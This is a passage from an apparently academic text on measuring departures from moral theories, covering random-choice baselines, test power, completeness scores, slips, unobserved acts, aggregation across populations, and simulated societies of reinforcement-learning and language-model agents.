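The last column shows how strong the evidence is. In *Are consumers rational?* (2021), Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues argue that the burden of proof should be on the theory. They start from the hypothesis that a consumer chooses at random, and accept approximate utility maximisation only if the data reject that hypothesis. Even Ana's shortfall isn't small enough to reject random choice at the usual 5% level, since about 7% of random choosers do at least as well. If she made the same three decisions again with the same gifts, that share would fall to about 1%. Ben's shortfall is unremarkable, although his hit rate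 is twice hers.

### Power, and who the random chooser stands for

Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, used random choice to judge a test before looking at people's results. The observer simulates people who pick at random from everything they can afford, and the share who fail is the test's power. For full compliance with the sum-maximising theory, a random chooser passes with probability 1/61 × 1 × 1/61 = 1/3,721, so the power is above 99.9%. The factor of 1 comes from p = 1, where every choice passes, so a test that used only p = 1 would have no power.

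Economists can also build a powerless test by accident. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, describe an experiment with two budgets, one of which offers more of everything. No pair of choices from these budgets can be inconsistent, so every participant passes the test.

Andreoni and colleagues also criticise Bronars's method for spreading random choices evenly, which real people don't do. A test can then detect random choosers through choices no real person would make. When they centred the random choices on participants' average choices, the power of Andreoni and Miller's giving experiment fell from 75% to 44%. They also describe building artificial people by drawing each decision at random from those real participants made in the same situation.

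If an observer does this with the four people in the token example, the artificial givers have an average hit rate of 1/2 and an average shortfall of about 36. Ben's shortfall of 40 is slightly better than the average under uniform random choice but worse than this new baseline. Ben and Cal's advantage in hit rate falls from 0.32 to 0.17.

The most useful comparison for a moral theory is often with the rival explanation that people actually suspect. For Cal, that is selfishness, since nobody thinks he chose at random. His hit at p = 1/2 is strong evidence against random choice, but it is no evidence against selfishness because a selfish person's record would be identical to his. Compared with a selfish person, Ana saves 45 units of value, Dee 30 and Ben 20.

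### Between a baseline and the best attainable score

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compare a model with a ceiling as well as a baseline. They define its completeness as

(naive error − model's error) / (naive error − best attainable error).

The naive error is the error of a crude rule, such as guessing at random. The best attainable error is the smallest that any rule could achieve with the same information. One can estimate it with a lookup table that predicts the typical response other people gave in each situation.

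In one application, 179 students stated what 50 lotteries were worth to them. Predicting each lottery's average payout gave a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people misjudge probabilities, had an error of 67.38, only slightly above the lookup table's 65.58. The model is therefore 95% complete. Most of the remaining error comes from students valuing the same lottery differently, which no single prediction per lottery can capture.

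The same scale works for a moral theory. If random choice counts as 0 and full compliance as 1, a person with shortfall S scores 1 − S/45, which gives Ana 0.67, Dee 0.33, Ben 0.11 and Cal −0.33. The ceiling is now what the theory requires, whereas a predictive model's ceiling depends on how predictable people are. A model isn't faulted for variation that the available information can't predict. But if somebody makes the required gift on only half of all occasions, with no pattern, their failures to give are still wrong under the theory, even though they are hard to predict.

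A bad score also counts against a predictive model such as prospect theory, but not against a moral theory, because people who rarely maximise the sum of payoffs may be acting wrongly. And while a predictive model is better if it rules out more behaviour, a moral theory isn't better for forbidding more. Subtracting the area therefore helps us judge how strongly a record supports conformity, but it doesn't make anyone's conduct worse. Cal's gift at p = 1 complies fully, even though every other gift would have complied too.

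Predictive models usually have parameters that researchers adjust to the data, so a good fit may reflect flexibility. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore reports both a model's completeness and its restrictiveness, which measures how much conceivable behaviour the model can't match. Einsiedler scores theories using parameter values from earlier research instead of fitting them to the data under test. In an application to lotteries, expected utility theory kept 85% of its fitted completeness, cumulative prospect theory 66%, and disappointment aversion only 3%.

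Observers can fit a moral theory to the data if they choose it after seeing the record instead of fixing it in advance. For example, the lenient theory that accepts 90% of the best possible total permits 13 gifts at p = 1/2, 61 at p = 1 and 13 at p = 2, an average share of 0.48. Ana complies every time, so her predictive success rises from −0.01 to 0.52. This is fair evidence of conformity if the observer chose 90% beforehand. If the observer chose 90% because Ana had reached 92%, the score partly reflects that choice, and only new decisions could show whether she keeps to the standard.

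### Slips

People press the wrong key, misread a number or lose concentration. Suppose a committed follower of the sum-maximising theory makes the required gift nine times out of ten and otherwise gives a random amount. Their expected shortfall at p = 2 is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.

No slip can offset this, because a shortfall can't be less than 0. Economists often assume, as Andreoni and colleagues do, that errors in choices average out to zero, but even then the distances they produce do not. A maximin follower who means to give 30 tokens at p = 1, but gives 25 half the time and 35 the other half, gives the right amount on average and is always 5 tokens away. Averaging the gifts before measuring the distance would remove this error, but it would also give a perfect score to somebody who alternates between 0 and 60.

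Slips don't push everyone away from the theory. If a person whose intended gifts have shortfall S slips at rate e, and slips are random gifts, the expected shortfall over the three decisions is

(1 − e) × S + e × 45.

With e = 0.1, the committed follower's score rises from 0 to 4.5 and Ana's from 15 to 18. Cal's falls from 60 to 58.5, because some of his accidental gifts at p = 2 do good. Slips move everyone's score towards the score for random choice, so the differences between people look smaller than they are.

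If everyone slips at the same rate, slips don't change the order of people by expected shortfall, but rates may differ. A committed follower who slipped half the time would have an expected shortfall of 22.5, worse than the 15 that Ana reaches without slipping. An observer who knows the slip rate e can solve the formula for S. The observer has to measure e separately from the moral decisions, for example by offering a choice between receiving 5 tokens and receiving 1, where the answer is obvious. Otherwise the observer can't tell a careless follower from somebody who deliberately departs from the theory now and then.

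### Which situations the record contains

Fudenberg and colleagues show how much a score can depend on the situations that researchers pick. They tested a model of how people play games they haven't seen before. The model was 97% complete for games in which one action was clearly the best reply to a random opponent. It was 68% complete for games in which no action was always worse than another, and 67% complete for games in which the actions it expects from players who reason strategically miss the outcome with the largest combined payoff. Ideally, they would use the mix of situations that matters most in economic life, but they acknowledge that researchers may not know what that mix is.

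The same choice determines whether Cal does better than chance. His shortfall comes entirely from p = 2, where he is 30 units worse than a random chooser, while at p = 1/2 he is 15 units better. If the situation at p = 1/2 gets more than twice the weight of the one at p = 2, he beats chance on value as well as on hits. An experimenter could do this without noticing, by including three situations in which giving is wasteful for each one in which it is productive.

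Adding situations in which the theory permits everything is a less harmful mistake if the observer subtracts the area. Suppose the record contains eight decisions at p = 1 and one at each of the other values. Cal's hit rate rises from 67% to 90%, which looks like near-perfect compliance, but the area rises to 0.80, so his predictive success falls from 0.32 to 0.10.

To estimate how often someone goes wrong in ordinary life, an observer should weight situations by how often they occur there. But evidence that a particular theory guides the person must come from situations in which the theory and its rivals require different acts, even if those situations are rare. A single set of weights will therefore seldom serve both purposes. Einsiedler's framework requires researchers to state beforehand which kinds of situation a theory is meant to cover. An observer of moral conduct could do the same,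 so that nobody drops p = 2 after seeing Cal's gift.

### Acts that nobody saw

Some situations are missing from a record because the observer could not see what happened. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) studies this problem for programs that monitor whether other programs or robots obey rules. In its example, robots move between offices along corridors, and a rule forbids entering an occupied office. Cameras cover only some of the corridors.

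A monitor that misses some of a robot's acts can prove that the robot broke a prohibition, but not that it obeyed one, because the forbidden act may have happened off camera. It can also prove that the robot met an obligation, but not that it failed to. If an observer treats unseen acts as acts that didn't happen, the measured distance from a theory made of prohibitions will be too small, and the distance from a theory made of obligations will be too large. For example, someone who gives cash to neighbours and nothing to registered charities will seem to have neglected a duty to give if the observer sees only charity records.

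In simulations with up to 500 offices, a monitor that used only observed moves detected 31% of violations with cameras on 40% of the corridors, and 78% with cameras on 80%. Criado and Such improved on this by working out some of the unseen moves. In their example, a robot starts in office e, and a camera next records it leaving office a, so it must have moved from e to a. Another robot could have moved only to a or e, both of which were occupied, so it broke the rule either way. With this reasoning, the monitor detected 52% of violations with cameras on 40% of the corridors, and 95% with cameras on 80%.

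The simulated robots chose their moves at random and made no attempt to avoid the cameras, but people who know what an observer can see may behave worse where nobody is looking. Suppose someone faces 100 situations and violates a theory in 20 of them, and the observer sees 90% of the compliant acts but only 40% of the violations. The observer records 72 compliant acts and 8 violations, a violation rate of 10% instead of 20%. Watching for longer would only make the observer more confident in the wrong rate. An observer who knows that 20 acts are missing can report that the true number of violations is between 8 and 28, which is less precise but correct.

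## Measuring a population whose members differ

Observers often want one figure for how far a whole population, such as a charity's donors or all the running copies of a program, departs from a theory. Averaging everyone's conduct and measuring how far the average lies from the theory can understate the members' departures, because departures in opposite directions cancel.

### Average conduct and average distance

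Suppose two people make the token decision at p = 1, and one gives 0 tokens while the other gives 60. Their average gift is 30, which is what maximin requires, so their average conduct is at distance 0 from the theory. But each person is 30 tokens away from it, so their average distance is 30. Pooling situations in Halpern's framework hides departures in a similar way, except that in this example the departures cancel between people.

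The distance of the average can't exceed the average distance as long as the distance is convex. Let f(g) be the distance from a gift g to the nearest permitted gift. It is convex if its graph between any two gifts never rises above the straight line that joins them. For n people who give g₁ to gₙ,

f((g₁ + … + gₙ)/n) ≤ (f(g₁) + … + f(gₙ))/n.

Mathematicians call this Jensen's inequality. The two sides are equal when the graph is a straight line over the range of gifts people made. If distances are measured in tokens and there is a single required gift, the two sides are equal unless some people give too much while others give too little. If the observer squares the distances, the average squared distance equals the squared distance of the average gift plus the variance of the gifts, so the two sides are equal only when everyone gives the same amount.

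The four people in the token example compare with maximin as follows.

| | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin requires | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Average gift | 7.5 | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| Distance of the average gift | 32.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Average of the four distances | 32.5 | 7.5 | 17.5 |

The figures differ only at p = 2, where Ana and Dee give too much and Cal gives too little. Under the sum-maximising theory, the figures agree in every situation, because the theory requires giving 0 at p = 1/2 and all 60 at p = 2, so people can depart from it in only one direction in each situation.

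The inequality can fail if there is a gap between the permitted gifts. Suppose the tokens are doses of a medicine, a patient needs all 60 to recover, and the theory forbids only wasting them. It then permits only gifts of 0 and 60. One person who gives 0 and another who gives 60 both comply, but their average gift of 30 is as far from compliance as a gift can be.

Deviations also cancel out in real data. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, the students' average gift at p = 2 was 19.4 tokens, almost exactly the 20 that maximin requires. But the 40 students who kept everything were each 20 tokens away from that amount, and the 11 who always favoured the higher-value recipient were each 40 away. Those 51 students alone bring the average distance for all 176 to at least 7 tokens.

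An average match between language models and people may be similarly misleading. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) repeats a human experiment on cooperation in networks with language-model agents. The agents, like the people, cooperated at similar rates on two different networks. But individual agents differed less from one another than the human participants did, which comparing only the average rates would miss.

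### Choosing a summary

The average of the individual distances shows the departure per person, but not how it is spread. Four people who are each 15 tokens from a theory have the same average as three who comply fully and one who is 60 away. If the observer wants to know how many people comply closely enough, the share within some tolerance is a better figure. If one member's departure could be disastrous, as with surgeons or programs that control dangerous equipment, the largest distance matters most.

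| | From the sum-maximising theory | From maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual distance | 13.3 | 19.2 |
| Share within 15 tokens | 75% | 50% |
| Largest individual distance | 20 | 30 |

The share depends heavily on the tolerance. Under the sum-maximising theory, lowering the tolerance from 15 tokens to 13 reduces the share from 75% to 25%, because Ben and Dee are both 13.3 tokens away. Adding people to a sample can raise the largest distance but never lower it, so a large charity will tend to look worse than a small one even if their donors are alike. The distance that 95% of people stay within is safer for comparing groups of different sizes.

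Publishing the whole distribution of distances lets readers calculate any of these figures. It also shows whether a moderate average comes from many people who stray a little or from two groups, one compliant and one not. An official choosing between advising everyone and acting against a few offenders would need to know this.

### When the group's outcome is what matters

Some moral requirements apply to a group's combined effect, and others apply to each member's conduct. Suppose ten families fish a lake that can replace 100 fish a week. Nine families take 8 fish each and the tenth takes 28, so the total is exactly 100. If a theory forbids only exhausting the lake, the families comply with it, and the observer needs to know only that the average catch is 10. If a theory of fair shares allows each family 10 fish, the tenth family is 18 over its limit, and the others' restraint doesn't cancel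 that. A ban on lying also applies to each person, since one person's honesty does not make up for another's lie.

When a theory evaluates the group's outcome, the average gift is enough to measure the group's shortfall only if that outcome depends on the total given alone. At p = 2, each person's shortfall from the sum-maximising theory is 60 − g, so the four people's average gift of 27.5 is enough to calculate their combined shortfall of 130. Under maximin, the way gifts are distributed also matters. If one giver gives 0 and another gives 60 at p = 1, one of the two strangers and one of the two givers end with nothing. If both had given the average of 30, all four people would have ended with 30.

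The spread of motives can change the outcome too. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) trained groups of artificial agents by trial and error and varied how much weight each agent gave to others' rewards. In a task called Cleanup, the groups with the highest collective returns were mixed, and their members on average gave high weight to others' rewards. In a second task, the mixed groups with the highest median returns had both a high average concern for others and a wide spread around that average. Uniformly altruistic groups also shared their returns less equally than most other groups. An observer who knew only a group's average motive could therefore misjudge what the group would achieve, at least among agents like these.

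### People in different situations

Two people whose behaviour departs equally from a moral theory may have faced very different temptations. Backmann and colleagues paired their language models with one another and with opponents that always cooperated or always defected. In the story about the cleaning product, the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet varied little between opponents in the public goods game and more in the prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek-R1 showed the reverse pattern. A model's score therefore depends partly on its opponents.

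Differences in circumstance can reverse a comparison. Suppose the residents of two towns, Easton and Weston, make token decisions, and the observer measures their distance from the sum-maximising theory.

| | Distance at p = 1/2 | Distance at p = 2 | Share of decisions at p = 2 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easton | 5 | 30 | 80% | 25 |
| Weston | 10 | 35 | 20% | 15 |

Weston's residents are further from the theory in both situations, but Weston looks closer overall because they face the demanding situation less often.

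One remedy is to compare people only in situations both have faced. The observer then needs a record of the situation in which each choice was made, and enough situations that appear in both people's records. Two donors who received the same appeal are easy to compare, but two people with different jobs and incomes may share few situations, and nearly everybody may behave alike in those.

Another remedy is to give everyone's situations the same weights. If w(K) is the common weight of situation K and d(K) is a town's average distance there, the adjusted distance is

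Σ w(K) × d(K), summed over all situations K.

With equal weights, Easton's distance is 17.5 and Weston's is 22.5. Reweighting requires observations from each town in every situation with a positive weight. If Weston's residents had never faced p = 2, reweighting could not show what they would have done. If they had faced it only twice, those two decisions would carry half the weight in Weston's score.

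Both remedies also assume that the record describes the situations fully. Two people may both face p = 2, but if one needs the tokens for rent and the other doesn't, they are not in the same situation. Some people also choose their situations, such as someone who crosses the road to avoid a collector and so has a record of easier situations. Reweighting removes this advantage only if the observer has seen how the person behaves when a collector does reach them, and even then it doesn't count the avoidance.

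In a simulation, the experimenter can assign circumstances at random. Chhabra, Sama and colleagues, in *Evaluating Computational Models of Ethics for Autonomous Decision Making*, simulated agents that pass messages through a network. Forwarding a message leaves the agent in the middle worse off and benefits only the sender. Each agent's score is the number of messages it forwards minus the number it drops, divided by the total. If a theory requires forwarding every message, the expected distance from it is the share dropped, which equals (1 − score)/2.

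The mixed population had 400 agents, 100 for each of four rules named after deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and "transcendence". Under the transcendence rule, an agent partly identifies with others' interests. An agent's position in the network can affect its score, so Chhabra and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times with the agents placed at random and averaged the results. The utilitarian agents scored highest and the deontological agents lowest.

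That result doesn't show that deontology makes agents irresponsible, because the deontological agents, meant to represent Kant's universal law, estimate how often their neighbours forward messages and then do the same. They would be helpful among helpful neighbours. Random placement evens out their positions but not the mix of rules around them, and Chhabra and colleagues note that different proportions might change the results. If a rule responds to other people, its distance from a theory depends on who those people are, so the observer has to specify them.

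### A few decisions per person

Even when everyone faces the same situations, a short record makes people look more different than they are. Suppose each of 1,000 people violates a theory in 10% of decisions, and an observer sees ten decisions by each. About 35% of them will show no violations, and about 7% will show three or more. An observer who took these records at face value would conclude that some people comply fully and others violate the theory often, though all 1,000 have the same violation rate. The highest observed individual rate is especially unreliable, because there is about an 80% chance that at least one person will show five or more violations.

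This noise does not bias the population's average violation rate, but it inflates the spread between people, which an observer can partly correct. If a person's true rate is q and the record contains n independent decisions, chance alone gives the observed rate a variance of q(1 − q)/n, which is 0.009 in the example. Suppose the observed rates in another population also average 10% over ten decisions per person, but have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and so a variance of 0.0225. Roughly 0.009 of that variance is noise, so the true standard deviation is about 12 points.

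Correcting the spread doesn't tell the observer which people are further from the theory. A mixture of types can help identify them, because it uses everybody's records to interpret each person's. Bruhin and colleagues found that three types predicted behaviour almost as well as separate estimates for every student. Suppose an observer has seen two decisions by each person in a large population, and estimates from these records that 80% of people violate a theory 5% of the time and the other 20% do so half the time. Weighting the two types by how well they explain a person's record gives these estimates.

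| Violations in two decisions | Rate in the record | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8% |
| 1 | 50% | 31% |
| 2 | 100% | 48% |

The estimates are less extreme than the records because two decisions are weak evidence. Their accuracy also depends on the model's assumptions that there are two types, that people of the same type all have the same violation rate, and that nobody changes type between decisions. A person who always violates the theory fits neither type, and their estimated rate will never exceed 50%, however long their record.

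Pooling also raises a moral problem. The person with one violation in two decisions gets an estimate of 31% mainly because of what other people did. That is reasonable for describing a population, but someone facing blame or punishment could fairly object to being judged on strangers' conduct.

### Societies with known rules

In a simulated society, the programmer sets every agent's rule, so an observer can check a measurement against those rules. An observer of real people can't do this because their rules are hidden.

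Hegde, Agarwal and Rao (2020), in *Ethics, Prosperity and Society*, gave each simulated agent an ethics parameter ε between 0 and 1. The agents live on a grid. In most rounds, an agent and a neighbour play a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each chooses a level of cooperation from 0 to 1. In the other 5% of rounds, an agent either donates 20 units of its resources to a neighbour, with probability ε, or steals 20 from one.

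Every agent has an opinion of every other, which starts at 0.5 and stays between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation is the average opinion that the others have of it. By default, opinions change as follows:

- After a donation or theft, the target and 80% of the population raise their opinion of the agent by 0.01 for a donation or lower it by 0.03 for a theft.
- After a prisoner's dilemma, each player changes its opinion of the other by 0.004, upwards if the other cooperated at a level above 0.5 and downwards if not. This is the virtue criterion.
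- Each player also changes its opinion by 0.002, upwards if the two payoffs add up to more than 0 and downwards if not. This is the utilitarian criterion.

After 1,500 rounds in a population of 550 agents spread evenly over 11 values of ε, average reputation rose steeply with ε. Hegde and colleagues show this in graphs but give no single figure, such as a correlation, for how closely reputation tracked ε.

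The graphs show that the relationship between ε and reputation was far from linear. When donations and thefts changed opinions equally, reputation rose quickly around the middle values of ε and slowly at both ends. When thefts counted for more, it rose mainly among the more ethical agents. When donations counted for more, agents with ε above about 0.4 had nearly the same reputation.

Most of this follows from the expected change in opinion. If a donation raises opinions by u and a theft lowers them by v, the expected change is εu − (1 − ε)v, which is positive when ε is greater than v/(u + v). This threshold is 0.75 with the default values and 0.25 if the two are swapped. Agents above it drift towards a perfect reputation, and agents below it drift towards the worst possible one. Reputation can therefore rank agents roughly correctly but be a poor measure of how much they differ. With the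 default values, agents with ε = 0.7 and 0.8 can end up with very different reputations, while agents with ε = 0.1 and 0.2 can end up with almost the same one.

The simulation is also a weaker test of the utilitarian criterion than it appears. With the payoffs that Hegde and colleagues chose, the total in a prisoner's dilemma is three times the sum of the two cooperation levels. It is therefore above 0 unless both players defect completely, so almost everyone passes. The utilitarian criterion doesn't apply to donations and thefts, because they leave total resources unchanged. The link between reputation and ε therefore comes almost entirely from the virtue criterion, which rewards the same act that defines ε.

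*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a hunter-gatherer society of language-model agents. The agents could collect plants, hunt together, share, reproduce, rob and fight. Each run started with eight agents, two of each of four moral types. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, kin-focused agents about their families, reciprocal agents about those who showed similar concern for others, and universal agents about everyone.

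A separate language model then inferred each agent's type from its behaviour. It gave the correct type an average probability of 0.89 over eight runs, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Results were similar when either of two other models played the agents, and rewriting the prompts lowered the figure by at most 0.03. The model still sometimes confused reciprocal agents with kin-focused ones, because the two behave alike when both are helping.

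This result is encouraging for inferring motives from acts, but the conditions were favourable. The judge chose from a list of four types that was known to be complete. Each agent was instructed to act on its type and checked its plan against that type before acting. When Zhou and colleagues removed the memory, planning and checking steps, the figure fell to 0.67. People receive no such instructions, and many mix motives.

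The equal numbers of each type also helped. The judge gave selfish agents a 0.91 probability of being selfish, and other agents about 0.04 on average. If the judge labelled people selfish at those rates in a population where only 2% are selfish, about 5.4% would get the label, and two thirds of those labels would be wrong. An observer who knew the error rates could correct the estimated share to 2%, but couldn't tell which labels were wrong.

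In other runs, the agents couldn't see one another's types and had to infer them during the game. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and refused to work with them. Kin-focused agents seemed generally helpful until others had watched long enough to notice whom they helped. The agents had less information than the outside judge and were closer to the position of someone judging real people.

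### From simulated people to real ones

A measure that fails to recover the rules in a simulation, where behaviour is simple and the record complete, is unlikely to do better with people. If it succeeds, we can conclude only that it works for populations that resemble the simulated one. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 simulations of societies with language-model agents and found that many relied on subjective judgements of whether the agents were believable. They also point out that such a model can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a social pattern but not that it is necessary, since other mechanisms may produce the same pattern. Simulated agents may therefore give at realistic levels without having any of the motives of real givers.

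The details of a simulation can also matter more than the rule it assigns. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told language-model agents to be strategic and maximise their payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, writing the same instruction as plain prose, a bulleted list and a table. The change of format alone shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, and another model's by 1 point. An observer who inferred motives from GPT-5.2's cooperation would therefore have reported a large moral difference between agents assigned the same motive. Ye and colleagues argue that claims from such simulations should be no stronger than the tests of their robustness. By that standard, the small effect of rewording in Zhou and colleagues' simulation counts in its favour.

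Simulated populations may also be too uniform to test measures meant for diverse ones. In *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026), 540 agents from three families of language models drew on a shared store of materials in groups of four. Each agent then stated how much it would take at each level of taking by the others. Between 92% and 100% of each family's agents fell into the same cooperative type, and none chose to take the maximum regardless of what the others took. In human experiments with a similar questionnaire but a different game, roughly 30% of people are free riders. A mixture model would have little to separate in such a uniform population, so testing it there would not show how well it handles a real minority of free riders.

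Downes and colleagues suggest that language models lack diversity because they have nothing at stake, but they acknowledge that their experiment can't show this. The game contained no real conflict of interest, because the program granted every request in full, regardless of what remained in the store. In one version, agents had to take an average of at least 13.75 units per period to survive all eight periods, and between 22% and 32% of each family's agents did not. An observer who relied on the description of the game would have scored their restraint as cooperation, although it helped nobody and eliminated some of them.
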